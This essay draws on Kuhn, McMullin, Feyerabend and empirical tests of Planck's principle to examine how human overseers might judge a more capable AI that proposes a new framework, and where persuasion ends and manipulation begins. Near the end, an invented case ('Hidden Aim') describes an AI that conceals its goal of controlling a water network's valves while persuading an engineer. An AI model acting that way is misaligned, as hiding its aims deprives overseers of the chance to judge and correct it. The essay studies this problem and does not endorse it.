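# Persuasion and manipulation when an AI argues for a new conceptual framework

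## What did Kuhn claim about how scientists come to accept a new framework?

A conceptual framework is the set of shared concepts, model solutions, methods and standards that a research community uses to pose and solve its problems. Chemists changed frameworks when they stopped explaining burning by a substance called phlogiston and began explaining it by oxygen. The change altered what they counted as an element, which experiments they ran and which questions they thought worth asking. In the historical cases, people argued for the new framework to other people. An AI system more capable than its human overseers could also argue for one. It would tell them that some of their concepts are wrong and propose replacements, and they would have to decide whether to believe it.

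Overseeing an AI means evaluating its work and deciding what to accept, correct or stop. Overseers can do this directly when they could have done the work themselves. When the AI is more capable than they are, they cannot simply check its answer against their own, so researchers have looked for procedures that let a weaker party reliably judge a stronger one. In one such procedure, AI debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and attack each other's cases, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Recognising the better case may be easier than finding the answer unaided. But judges rely on the concepts they already have, and an AI that argues for a new framework is challenging those concepts.

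Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, gave the best-known account of how scientists come to accept a new framework. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that they do so partly through persuasion and partly through a change in how they see the evidence, because neither side can prove its case in terms the other accepts. Many philosophers took this to mean that science is irrational. Kuhn replied in a 1969 postscript that distinguished translating a rival view, being persuaded of it, and being converted to it. These distinctions fit the overseer's problem better than the book's more famous passages.

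### Frameworks, anomalies and crisis

Kuhn's word for a framework was "paradigm". He introduced it to mean "universally recognized scientific achievements that for a time provide model problems and solutions", but he also used it for the theories, instruments, methods and standards that a community adopts along with such an achievement. "Framework" here has the wider sense. The narrower sense also matters because it reflects how scientists learn. A student who can recite a law of mechanics still has to work through many problems until new situations start to look like the old ones, and Kuhn doubted that a full list of rules could replace this skill.

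Most research takes the framework for granted. Kuhn called this kind of research normal science and compared it to puzzle-solving, because the researcher expects a solution and knows roughly what it would look like. A result that doesn't fit the framework is an anomaly. Scientists usually set anomalies aside, and Kuhn did not blame them, since every theory fails to fit some results and a community that rejected theories for that reason would have none left. A crisis comes when repeated attempts to resolve troublesome anomalies fail and researchers lose confidence that the framework can handle them. Even then, in Kuhn's account, they test the framework against a rival, never against nature alone.

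The phlogiston theory, Kuhn's recurring example, had real successes. Chemists who held it said that bodies burn because they are rich in phlogiston and release it as they burn. They thought every metal was an earth combined with phlogiston, which could account for why metals have much more in common than their ores do. The theory could also account for why acids form when carbon or sulphur burns, and why the volume of air decreases when something burns in a closed vessel.

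By the early 1770s the phlogiston theory was in trouble, partly because of gases. Joseph Black had shown in 1756 that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) consistently differs from ordinary air. Other chemists then isolated so many gases, with such varied properties, that they could no longer apply the theory consistently. Kuhn thought there were almost as many versions of it as there were chemists working on gases. It was also hard to explain why many bodies gain weight when roasted if roasting drives phlogiston out of them. Defenders suggested that phlogiston might have negative weight, or that fire particles might enter the body as phlogiston leaves, but each new answer made it harder to say what the theory was.

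In 1774 the British chemist Joseph Priestley collected the gas that red oxide of mercury gives off when heated. He took it for nitrous oxide, and a year later for common air with less phlogiston than usual, or "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier worked with the same gas and reported in 1775 that it was air itself, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. He built a new theory of combustion around this gas, now called oxygen, in which burning bodies absorb it. Priestley never accepted this. Lavoisier had doubted the phlogiston theory before he began these experiments, and in 1772 he had left a sealed note with the French Academy recording his view that burning bodies absorb part of the air. Kuhn thought these earlier doubts helped Lavoisier to find in the gas something that Priestley could not.

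### What the two sides lacked in common

Kuhn called rival frameworks incommensurable, a word mathematicians use for the side and diagonal of a square because no unit measures both exactly. He gave three reasons why defenders of rival frameworks fail to engage fully with each other's views: they hold different standards, mean different things by the same words, and see different things.

The two sides disagree about which problems a theory has to solve and what counts as solving them. Phlogiston chemists thought that chemistry should explain the qualities of substances (why one is acidic, another metallic, another combustible) by a few "principles" that the substances contain. Lavoisier's reform eventually did away with the principles. Chemists then could not explain why metals are so alike, and for much of the nineteenth century they did not consider it a fault in a theory that it left such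 qualities unexplained. Philosophers now call this loss of a legitimate question and its accepted answer Kuhn-loss. It was not permanent, since chemists returned to such questions in the twentieth century with much success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, he later specified that a successor must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems, though it may lose some qualitative explanations. Even with that limit, anyone comparing the theories by counting solved problems would first have to decide whether to include the likeness of the metals, and the two sides disagreed about that.

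Words also change their meaning. Lavoisier's followers reclassified metals from compounds to elements, and they treated an ore as a compound where Priestley had seen an elementary earth. They kept the word "element" but applied it to different substances, and the meanings of related words changed too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives a simpler example from astronomy. Followers of Ptolemy applied "planet" to the sun and not to the earth, and followers of Copernicus did the reverse. Kuhn argued that the two sides cannot fix this by stipulating definitions, because they learned such words partly from examples and cannot state the criteria by which they apply them.

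Kuhn had the most difficulty with the claim about seeing. He wrote that members of the two camps "practice their trades in different worlds." In his example, Lavoisier saw oxygen where Priestley saw dephlogisticated air. In the Postscript, he restated the point: two people can receive the same stimulus and have different sensations, because a good deal of neural processing lies between the two and education shapes part of it. He did not mean that the gas had changed or that scientists see whatever they please. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the oxygen example stretches this idea, because nobody literally sees oxygen the way one sees a duck.

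A laboratory test that Kuhn described is a better example. Priestley and Lavoisier both measured the "goodness" of an air by shaking two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring what remained. From experience, they expected ordinary air to leave one volume and any other gas to leave more. The new gas, oxygen, left close to one volume, so both men took it for a kind of air. Priestley tried other proportions only much later, and partly by accident. When he used four times as much nitric oxide, almost nothing remained. By trusting the standard procedure, he had also committed himself to the view that no gas could behave as oxygen does. This example concerns instruments more than eyesight, which makes it more useful to overseers, because their standard tests also rest on expectations about what can turn up.

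Kuhn compared the change of view to a gestalt switch, in which a drawing of a duck comes to look like a rabbit, but he noted that the comparison has limits. Someone looking at the drawing can switch back and forth, or look at just the lines, and so knows that the drawing hasn't changed. In an experiment with trick playing cards, the subjects at first took the odd cards for ordinary ones, and the experimenter could tell them what they had really seen. Scientists have no higher authority than their eyes and instruments to appeal to. If they had one, Kuhn added, it would itself become the source of their data. The overseers of an AI that knows far more than they do are still trying to decide whether to give it the experimenter's authority, even if it may seem to have it already.

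### Why neither side could prove its case

Kuhn remarked that the competition between frameworks is "not the sort of battle that can be resolved by proofs". In a logical or mathematical proof, the parties agree on the premises and rules of inference at the start. If they disagree about the conclusion, they can retrace the steps one at a time until one of them has to admit a mistake. Kuhn pointed out that this works only while both accept the same starting points. Once they discover that they differ over what a rule means or how it applies, they have to argue about the premises, with no earlier agreement to appeal to.

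The argument from weight shows the difficulty. Its premises are that a roasted metal gains weight and that whatever gains weight has gained matter, and its conclusion is that roasting adds something to the metal. The argument is valid, but many seventeenth-century chemists would have rejected the second premise because they did not always measure the amount of matter in a body by its weight. Chemists came to insist on this premise only as they absorbed Newton's theory of gravitation. A phlogiston chemist of the 1770s who believed in negative weight could also reject it. Another could accept the whole argument and add that phlogiston had left the metal while something heavier entered.

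Each side therefore uses its own framework to defend that framework. Kuhn agreed that such arguments are circular but denied that this makes them worthless. People who argue from inside a new framework can show clearly what research would be like there. This can be very persuasive, but it cannot compel those who refuse to reason from within the framework.

The reasons Kuhn gave for why scientists accept a new framework are mostly conventional. Its supporters do best when they can claim to have solved the problems that caused the crisis in the old one, as Lavoisier could for problems about gases and weight. Greater quantitative precision also helps, as do successful predictions of things nobody had suspected. Some scientists respond to neatness or simplicity. Kuhn said these reasons function as values, which people can share but still apply differently, or weigh differently when they conflict.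 He thought no neutral algorithm leads everyone to the same choice.

In chemistry, the evidence for the phlogiston and oxygen theories was closely balanced for a while. Priestley argued, with great success, that Lavoisier's early theory could not account for the growing number of known gases. The burning of hydrogen counted in favour of phlogiston until chemists discovered the composition of water. Even after the oxygen theory had won, its supporters could not explain how carbon yields a combustible gas, a fact that phlogiston chemists had cited as strong support for their view.

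The first scientists to adopt a new framework therefore cannot be relying on the record alone. Kuhn wrote that they need faith that it will succeed with the many problems it still faces, knowing only that the old one has failed with a few. A sense of elegance sometimes supplies that faith, though he conceded that people who desert a tradition for such reasons alone have often turned out to be mistaken. If the early supporters are competent, they develop the framework until they have stronger arguments for it, and others follow. Few of Lavoisier's contemporaries hesitated for more than a decade. Some holdouts never accept the new framework, and Patton, in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, finds Kuhn frank about this. Kuhn called Priestley unreasonable for resisting as long as he did, but could find no point at which the resistance became illogical. Kuhn's account gives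 an overseer no rule for when to give in to an argument or when it is still safe to refuse.

### Translation, persuasion and conversion

Kuhn argued in the Postscript that people in different frameworks can do a great deal to understand each other if they recognise that they belong to different language communities and become translators. He was replying to critics who had read the book as saying that such people cannot communicate at all, and so can choose between frameworks only for personal and subjective reasons.

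Kuhn described how the two sides can come to understand each other. They first look for the words that each camp uses without difficulty but that constantly cause trouble between them. Then they use the everyday vocabulary they share to work out what the other would see and say in a given situation. They have to resist dismissing the other's odd remarks as error or madness. A follower of Lavoisier who wanted to understand Priestley would start by identifying "element", "principle" and "phlogiston" as troublesome words. He would describe experiments in plainer terms (the red powder, the heating, the reading on the balance) and ask what Priestley would say about each result. In time he could predict Priestley's answers and describe, in his own language, the world according to Priestley's theory. Avoiding the disputed words may make the sentences very long. Kuhn invited readers to imagine the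 chemists Proust and Berthollet arguing about the composition of compounds without the word "element".

Kuhn expected translation to work because of what people have in common. The two sides receive the same stimuli and have the same general neural apparatus. They also share an everyday language and, except for the immediate past, a history. An AI and its overseers may have less in common. Kuhn thought translation was hard even for scientists. He said that most people find it threatening, and that those who try it usually stop once a conversion has happened or they are satisfied that none will.

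Kuhn defined persuading someone as convincing them that one's own view is superior and ought to replace theirs. This can happen without translation. The new camp can usually produce a few results that both sides describe in the same words and that the old camp cannot explain. Some people are persuaded by these results alone. They do not know how the new camp achieves them, but they conclude that what it is doing is clearly right and that they must learn it. Kuhn thought this reaction comes most easily to people just entering a field, who have not yet taken on either side's commitments. Overseers would be persuaded in the same way if they accepted an AI's framework because its predictions kept coming true, even though they could not understand its explanations.

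Established scientists usually want more before they accept a new framework. Translation helps persuade them, because they begin to see how a statement they had found opaque could seem like an explanation to someone else. They can always find counterarguments, and there is no rule for weighing the arguments on each side. But Kuhn held that once the new framework's supporters have met challenge after challenge, only "blind stubbornness" can explain continued resistance.

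Kuhn distinguished conversion from persuasion, a difference he said he had only recently fully recognised. A scientist can translate a new theory, and even agree that it is better than the old one, without adopting it as their own. For that they have to "go native", which means finding that they are thinking in the new language and no longer translating from it. Nobody can do this by choice, however good their reasons for wanting to. Kuhn wrote that at some point in learning to translate, the scientist finds that he "has slipped into the new language without a decision having been made".

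Some scientists are persuaded by a new theory but never converted to it. Kuhn had in mind those who first met relativity or quantum mechanics in their middle years, became fully persuaded, and still could not feel at home in the new physics. Such a scientist may use the new theory, but does so "as a foreigner in a foreign environment". This is possible only because there are already natives, scientists who are at home in the theory, and Kuhn called the foreigner's work parasitic on theirs. Overseers whom an AI had persuaded but not converted would also be foreigners, but they might have only the AI to rely on, whereas Kuhn's foreigners had a whole community of human natives who checked one another's work.

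Good reasons still give a person a motive for conversion and make it more likely, and translation may offer a starting point, but Kuhn said explicitly that neither amounts to conversion. If people convert without deciding to, the feeling that a new framework suddenly makes sense is weak evidence that the framework is sound, though Kuhn did not draw this conclusion. The feeling reflects a change in the person, and long enough immersion might produce it for a bad framework as well as a good one. Overseers who have to defend a verdict can cite only the reasons that persuaded them.

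### The later, local version

In 1962 Kuhn used "incommensurability" to cover differences in standards, meanings and perception. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traced how he narrowed it, first to language and then to a small part of language. Twenty years later, in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn defended what he called local incommensurability, the view that most terms shared by two theories keep their meaning, and that problems arise only for a small group of terms, usually defined by means of each other, and for the sentences that contain them.

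Kuhn again used phlogiston as his example. Modern chemists still use much of the language of eighteenth-century chemistry, but they can't translate "phlogiston", "principle" and "element" as chemists used them then. Each of these words is explained using the others, so a learner has to acquire all three together before using any of them. A modern chemist can say what "phlogiston" referred to in various particular cases, but no modern term or phrase can replace it in every case.

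Kuhn's later thesis was that no language exists into which both theories can be translated without residue or loss. This is mostly compatible with the 1969 Postscript, where he recommended translation as a remedy, because he meant a laborious restatement that conveys much of the content. In the years that followed, he stressed that translation always involves compromise.

Kuhn thought that incommensurable theories could still be compared. In a right-angled triangle with two equal sides, the longest side has no common unit with the other two, but their lengths can be compared as precisely as one likes. Sankey suggests that theories might be comparable in a similar way, because statements that differ in meaning can still conflict if their terms refer to the same things. If Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" referred, on some occasion, to the gas in Lavoisier's vessel, the two men could make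 incompatible claims about that gas.

Scholars disagree about whether the local version was a retreat. Sankey found little in common between Kuhn's first account and his last. Kuhn maintained that he had meant the local version from the start, and McDowell (2025) argues the same. The 1962 text can support either reading. Kuhn wrote there that communication between the camps is "inevitably partial", not impossible, but on the same page he wrote that the move to Einstein's physics required scientists to shift the whole web of concepts at once.

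The narrower thesis is more hopeful for overseers, whichever reading is right, because it leaves them a large vocabulary in which an AI can state predictions and they can check them. But Kuhn observed in the Postscript that the translation difficulties cluster most densely around the phenomena on which the choice of theory most depends. Chemists of both camps could read a balance and agree that the roasted metal had grown heavier, but to say what the reading showed, they had to talk about elements, principles and phlogiston.

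## Did the frameworks that won do so by good arguments?

If nobody can prove that a new framework is better, something other than proof must persuade scientists to adopt it. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, wrote in 1970 that Kuhn had made scientific revolutions a matter of "mob psychology". Other critics said that debates between frameworks, as Kuhn described them, were displays of persuasion without real deliberation. A judge could learn from past frameworks' success what a good argument for a new framework looks like only if those frameworks won by good reasons.

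Kuhn replied at length in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), calling the charge a total misunderstanding. He listed five characteristics of a good scientific theory. It is accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It is consistent with itself and with other accepted theories. It has broad scope, covering more than the facts it was designed to explain. It is simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected. And it is fruitful, leading researchers to new phenomena or to relationships they had not noticed.

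Kuhn said he would have given these values far more space in his book if they had not been so standard, and he agreed with traditional philosophers that they play a vital role when scientists choose between theories. He denied only that they are enough to settle the choice, because they are imprecise and often conflict.

### Copernicus against Ptolemy

In Ptolemy's second-century system, the sun and planets circle a stationary earth. In 1543, Copernicus put the sun near the centre and had the earth move around it. Both had to explain why the planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards against the stars. Ptolemy placed each planet on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger one. In Copernicus's system, a planet only appears to move backwards, and this happens when the earth overtakes a slower planet or a faster planet overtakes the earth.

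Kuhn used this case to show how the values can conflict. Accuracy favoured neither system until Johannes Kepler drastically revised the sun-centred one, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kepler would not have done that work without some other reason to prefer the sun-centred system. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time used a stationary central earth to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds move slowly across the sky, and nobody had a replacement for that physics.

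Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in only one sense. To explain just the general pattern of the planets' motions, it needed one circle for each planet where Ptolemy's needed two. This sense mattered to Kepler and Galileo, but Kuhn pointed out that it was not the most natural one for a working astronomer. Astronomers spent their time computing where a planet would be on a given date, and Copernicus's system saved them no labour. An astronomer in 1560 who cared most about consistency, and who took simplicity to mean less computing, had good reasons to reject the better framework.

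Ernan McMullin, a philosopher and historian of science, thought Kuhn had still underrated Copernicus. In his 1957 book on the Copernican revolution, Kuhn had called the initial choice between the two systems "a matter of taste". McMullin replied in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science* that Copernicus had offered explanations where Ptolemy had only stipulations. Venus and Mercury, for example, never appear far from the sun. To account for this, Ptolemy had to require that the centres of their epicycles always lie on the line from the earth to the sun. In the Copernican system, they always appear near the sun because their orbits are smaller than the earth's.

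A moving earth explains other coincidences in the same way. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are brightest when they are opposite the sun in the sky, which is when a moving earth would be closest to them. Kepler noticed that every planet in Ptolemy's scheme has one circle with a period of exactly one year, although Ptolemy took the planets to be independent of one another. If the earth moves, that year is the time the earth takes to orbit the sun, and it appears in every planet's motion because astronomers are watching from the earth.

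Ptolemy could predict all these facts by adjusting his circles, so comparing the two theories' predictions would miss the difference between them. McMullin said the advantage of Copernicus's theory was its coherence, meaning the absence of devices added only to make the predictions come out right. He argued that coherence is a reason to think a theory is true, not just a source of aesthetic pleasure. Copernicus's arguments still fell short of proof, and he overstated them when he wrote that the brightness of the outer planets "proves" that they circle the sun.

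### Good reasons that do not compel

McMullin defended Kuhn's view that good reasons need not compel agreement, so two sides can fail to convince each other without either being irrational. He added that this also happens outside revolutions. At the time, palaeontologists were divided over what caused the Cretaceous extinction and planetary physicists over where the moon came from, although each group shared a framework. He suspected that disputes vary in how hard they are to settle, with no sharp line between ordinary ones and revolutions.

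This defence of Kuhn works only if the values survive the change of framework. In 1962 he wrote that standards usually change with the framework. By 1977 he held that the five values, if stated vaguely enough, are permanent attributes of science, and that scientists change their understanding of them more slowly than they change their theories. He accepted that if values had changed as fast and as completely as theories, choosing a theory would have meant choosing values too, and neither choice could have justified the other.

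McMullin tested the claim by asking how deep the changes in Kuhn's examples went. The discovery of X-rays was a shallow revolution, because it upset physicists' expectations about their cathode-ray equipment but left their theories and standards almost unchanged. The chemical revolution went deeper, since it brought in a new theory and a new set of problems. But as far as McMullin could tell, Priestley and Lavoisier judged theories by the same sorts of criteria, even if they weighted them differently. So the dispute over what chemistry should explain, which Kuhn stressed, looks more like a disagreement about priorities than one between two kinds of rationality.

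The seventeenth-century change in physics and astronomy was the only deep revolution on McMullin's list. Galileo's followers used measurement, mathematics and idealised cases in ways that Aristotle's followers considered illegitimate, so the two groups disagreed even about how to settle their disputes. McMullin thought the change could still count as rational because of the order in which Galileo argued. Galileo first tried to undermine Aristotle's physics on its own terms, then presented an alternative that did better by criteria an Aristotelian might be persuaded to accept. An advocate who wants a judge to change standards can likewise first make a case that succeeds by the standards the judge already has.

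### Fresnel's bright spot

In 1818 the French Academy of Sciences held a prize competition on diffraction, the spreading of light that produces fringes at the edges of shadows. Many leading French physicists thought that light consisted of particles. Augustin Fresnel, a civil engineer, entered a theory in which it was a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, supported the particle theory. He worked through Fresnel's mathematics and found a consequence that seemed absurd. If a small round disc blocks the light from a point source, there should be a bright spot at the centre of the disc's shadow. Every point on the rim is equally far from that centre, so waves passing the rim arrive there in step and reinforce one another. François Arago, another judge, did the experiment and saw the spot, and Fresnel won the prize.

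This was about as fair as a test of a framework can be. Poisson could derive the prediction without thinking like a wave theorist, using only mathematics that both sides accepted, and both sides could recognise a bright spot. He opposed the theory, so he had a strong motive to find a flaw in it. Fresnel could not have adjusted the theory to fit the result, because he had not derived the prediction himself.

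Yet the spot did not convert Poisson. The philosopher John Worrall argued in 1989 that the judges gave it no special weight in their report, and that the particle theorists among them did not change their views. They could accept that Fresnel's formulas correctly described the fringes and hope that someone would later derive them from particles. The wave theory prevailed only over the following years, as Fresnel and others extended it to more phenomena. Even a striking success gave particle theorists a good reason to switch without forcing them to, much as one would expect from McMullin's account.

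### Galileo and the tower argument

Galileo's campaign for the Copernican system in the early seventeenth century is a harder case for anyone who thinks that good arguments won. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend made it the central example in *Against Method* (1975) and claimed that Galileo succeeded partly through propaganda. Much of Feyerabend's evidence comes from Galileo's treatment of the tower argument, one of the main objections to a moving earth.

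The argument against a turning earth starts from the fact that a stone dropped from a tower falls straight down and lands at the foot of the wall. If the earth turned eastward once a day, the ground in Italy would carry the tower roughly a kilometre east in the about three seconds a stone takes to fall fifty metres. The stone, no longer attached to the tower, should be left behind and land far to the west. Since it doesn't, the argument goes, the earth does not turn.

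Galileo accepted the observation but attacked two assumptions behind the argument: that a stone seen to fall vertically really is moving vertically, and that a released stone stops sharing the tower's motion. In his *Dialogue* of 1632, he answered that people cannot see motion they share with what they are looking at. If the earth turns, the tower, the stone and the observer all travel east together, and the stone keeps this motion as it falls. Its true path combines the fall with the earth's rotation, but the observer sees only the fall. The stone would land at the foot of the tower whether or not the earth moved, so its fall could not settle the question.

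Feyerabend called such hidden assumptions natural interpretations, meaning ideas so closely joined to perception that people do not notice them. Michalska (2012) explains in *Nauka — dyskurs czy propaganda?* (Polish for "Science: discourse or propaganda?") that he contrasted Galileo with Francis Bacon and Immanuel Kant. Bacon wanted to strip all natural interpretations away, which Feyerabend thought would leave a person too disoriented to begin doing science. Kant treated them as fixed presuppositions of science. Galileo used the Copernican theory to identify his opponents' assumptions, then offered others in their place.

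Feyerabend admired how Galileo got readers to accept a different view of motion. One of the characters in the *Dialogue* imagines a pen on a ship sailing from Venice to the coast of Syria. An artist could fill a page with drawings during the voyage, while the pen's true path through space would be one long line with tiny wobbles. Readers already accepted that the motion they saw on a boat could differ from the real motion, but on solid ground they took the two to be the same. Galileo extended the idea from boats to everything on the earth, and he wrote as if his readers had always known it and only needed to be reminded. Feyerabend called this a psychological trick because it hid from readers how much he was asking them to change.

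Galileo also lacked much of the science he needed. According to Feyerabend, a serious test of the Copernican system required a theory of how the atmosphere bends light, a theory of how the eye and the telescope work, and a new account of motion. Galileo had only part of the account of motion. He could build a telescope but could not properly explain why anyone should trust what it showed in the sky. So he wrote brilliantly and staged demonstrations, including telescope sessions for patrons and opponents in Rome in 1611. Feyerabend admired all this. He compared a contest between a new way of describing observations and an established one to a fight between a child and an adult, and he thought propaganda kept the new one alive until better reasons arrived. He was attacking philosophers who wanted scientists to follow fixed rules of method, because he thought such rules would have killed the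 Copernican theory.

Maurice Finocchiaro, a scholar of Galileo's arguments, denied that this history shows Galileo was irrational. In *Feyerabend's Against Method* (2021) he called Feyerabend's position "pseudo-irrationalistic". He argued that Galileo proceeds rationally even in Feyerabend's account, provided that rationality has room for rhetoric. Some of what Galileo did to hold his readers' attention was outside logic but not contrary to it, and other practices that philosophers had neglected are in fact forms of reasoning. The reply to the tower argument is still a good one when stated in full without the ship or the flattery.

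Michalska went further and argued that even if Feyerabend had the history right, Galileo's campaign was not propaganda. She relied on Jürgen Habermas's distinction between communicative action, in which people seek understanding and leave their listeners able to examine and criticise what they say, and strategic action, in which they use language to produce a response they want. She reserved "propaganda" for systematic strategic action by people who have power over their audience. Galileo had neither the power nor the wish to control his colleagues. He was asking them to take on long and risky work, and he exposed himself to failure. For example, when he offered the Spanish crown a navigation method based on the moons of Jupiter, the Spaniards could have tested it.

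Her argument is more convincing about the telescope and the navigation method than about the ship. Anyone could look through the telescope and dispute what they saw, as many did. A reader who believes he is only being reminded of what he already thinks has less chance to object, even when the author has no power over him. Her definition is also less reassuring when an AI is the advocate, because an AI may well have the advantage over its audience that Galileo lacked.

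Galileo also used a bad argument. He thought the tides were the best physical evidence for a moving earth, because the earth's daily rotation and its yearly motion around the sun would combine to speed up and slow down the seas. This is wrong, and he dismissed the idea that the moon has anything to do with the tides. McMullin notes that Galileo had to speak of demonstration to be taken seriously, since natural philosophers were not yet used to arguing from probability, but he had no demonstration. His audience had also heard a reasonable argument for a stationary earth, based on the tower.

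### Do opponents change their minds or die?

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Kuhn quoted the remark in 1962 and observed that Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death and that Newton's work took more than half a century to win general acceptance, especially on the Continent. If Planck was right, we can learn little from the historical record about whether arguments can persuade an experienced judge.

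Researchers have tested the remark by checking whether younger scientists accept a new theory sooner than older ones. In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond studied British scientists' acceptance of the evolution of species, using opinions the scientists wrote down in the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Hektoen International, an online journal of medical humanities, gives the sample as 78 scientists. Those who still rejected evolution after 1869 were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Most had accepted it by then, and among them age made no difference to how quickly they did so.

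The chemical revolution shows a similar pattern. H. Gilman McCann's *Chemistry Transformed* (1978) studied scientific papers from 1760 to 1795 and found that younger authors were more likely to use the oxygen theory. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger authors took the lead only after 1785, when the theory was already winning.

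Geologists provide the clearest evidence against Planck's claim. Until the 1960s, most of them believed that the continents stay where they are. Peter Messeri (1988) used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find the year each began working on the assumption that the continents move. Those who had switched by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. The gap shrank and then reversed after 1966, once professional opinion had shifted. Messeri argued that taking up a disreputable theory is risky and that senior scientists have less to lose by it. He also noted that Planck's own early work had won acceptance in little more than ten years, and that one of its leading opponents was only five years older than Planck.

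The speed of the change in geology also counts against the idea that opponents had to die first. The physicist James Trefil writes that the field gave up the idea of a fixed earth in less than five years when faced with overwhelming data, such as the magnetic patterns on the ocean floor. Geologists also had some good reasons for their earlier resistance. When Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift decades before, some of his claims were false, and he lacked a workable mechanism for moving the continents, which plate tectonics later supplied.

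A larger study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), seems at first to support Planck. It looked at what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. It used the subject matter of each scientist's recent papers to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had been active, and compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. If the eminent scientists had been holding their subfields back, other people should have published more there after the deaths than in the comparison subfields.

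After a star scientist died, papers in the subfield by scientists who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent. The increase was largest among the papers later cited most, at about 38 per cent for the top one per cent. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and they tended not to build on the star's work. The stars had not been keeping them out directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on panels that award public research grants and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure.

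But these newcomers did not overturn the accepted ideas in the subfields they entered, so the study concerns research within a settled framework. It also measures who publishes rather than whether anyone changes their mind. Azoulay and colleagues say that tests of Planck's claim about revolutionary ideas have found little support for it. Still, their result shows that one authority's standing can keep good work from appearing, even if that authority does nothing to stop it.

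Other findings suggest that age plays some role. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which covers nearly all biomedical papers since 1946, found that younger researchers' papers are more likely to build on new ideas. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, cite a review that called the evidence on Planck's principle mixed. Their own study of about 23,000 works of English-language fiction found that topics changed more because new authors arrived and old ones left than because authors changed their interests. Novelists have no experiments that might show they chose the wrong topic, so fiction gives some idea of how a field changes without pressure from evidence. Geologists faced that pressure, and many of them changed their minds in mid-career.

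All the tests of scientific revolutions start with frameworks that won, most of which scientists still accept, and examine who adopted them early. So they cannot show how often scientists adopt bad frameworks just as readily, or how many good ones disappeared because nobody adopted them.

### The community as the judge

Judging a framework only by how people argue for it can lead to error in either direction. Galileo flattered his readers and relied on a false theory of the tides, but the Copernican claim he defended, that the earth moves, is true. The defenders of the tower argument reasoned carefully from what everyone could see, and they were wrong. Poor methods of persuasion are still a reason for suspicion, because they deprive listeners of a chance to check the claim. They show that listeners have not yet received a good reason to accept it, though one may exist.

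Kuhn did not expect any individual to choose correctly between frameworks at the time. Since the shared values cannot dictate each scientist's choice, he argued, it is better to trust the collective judgment of people trained to apply them. "What better criterion could there be", he had asked in 1962, "than the decision of the scientific group?" Kuhn meant a group of specialists who know the field, have done research in it and care about accuracy and the other values, though to Lakatos this sounded like leaving the choice to the mob.

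He also thought it useful that such people disagree. If they all followed one rule, they would all drop an old theory at once, perhaps too early, or all ignore a new one that needed work. Because they weigh the values differently, a few develop the new theory while it is still weak, as Kepler did with Copernicus's, and others keep improving the old one. By the time the group decides, people with different commitments have tested both theories for years. The group can still be slow or wrong, and the study of star scientists suggests that it works less well when its members defer to one dominant figure.

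The Copernican revolution took about 150 years, from Copernicus's book to Newton's *Principia*. The people who completed it had evidence that did not exist when the argument began, and they had dropped Galileo's theory of the tides. An overseer who must accept or reject an AI's new framework after a single exchange would be in the position of Galileo's first readers. Adding more overseers would reproduce Kuhn's safeguard only if they could work with the framework themselves, disagree about it and wait for results.

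## What separates persuasion from manipulation when the standards are in dispute?

Galileo flattered his readers into accepting something true. Whether he manipulated them depends on the definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. They usually contrast manipulation with coercion, which leaves people no acceptable alternative, and with rational persuasion, which gives them reasons and evidence they can assess. Someone judging an AI's new framework needs a definition she can apply before she knows whether the framework is sound. But the AI is asking her to change the standards she would normally use to judge it.

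Two invented cases can test each definition. An engineer runs a city's water network and sorts its failures by the part that broke, such as a valve, joint or pump. An AI proposes a framework in which the basic event is a pressure wave travelling through the whole network, and a broken valve is often just the place where the wave did damage. The framework is true, but the engineer can't know that yet.

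In *Teaching*, the AI takes her through sixty past failures. She predicts what the records will show, and it explains where she went wrong. After some weeks, she sees a pressure wave in a new failure before she has thought about which part broke. The AI wanted her to understand the network, and it told her so. In *Hidden Aim*, the AI uses the same sixty failures and the same sound arguments, word for word. It wants to control all the valves, which it hasn't told her, and it chose this material because an engineer who thinks about the whole network will be more willing to let one system do that.

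### Bypassing reason and hiding influence

One common idea, that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, excludes most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates bypassing with subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a message flashes by too fast to notice and viewers buy a drink without considering whether they want one. But people also call it manipulation when a man makes his friend feel guilty for preferring a different plan. She still thinks about what to do, and guilt is one of the things she weighs.

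Lowering the bar creates the opposite problem, because too much then counts as manipulation. If manipulation is any influence that works by something other than reasons, it includes showing a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs to people who already know the risks. It also includes dressing well for a job interview, since one good suit is little evidence of what a person is like every day. A defender of this definition can reply that emotions are part of reasoning, but must then say which appeals to emotion are legitimate, which the definition was supposed to settle.

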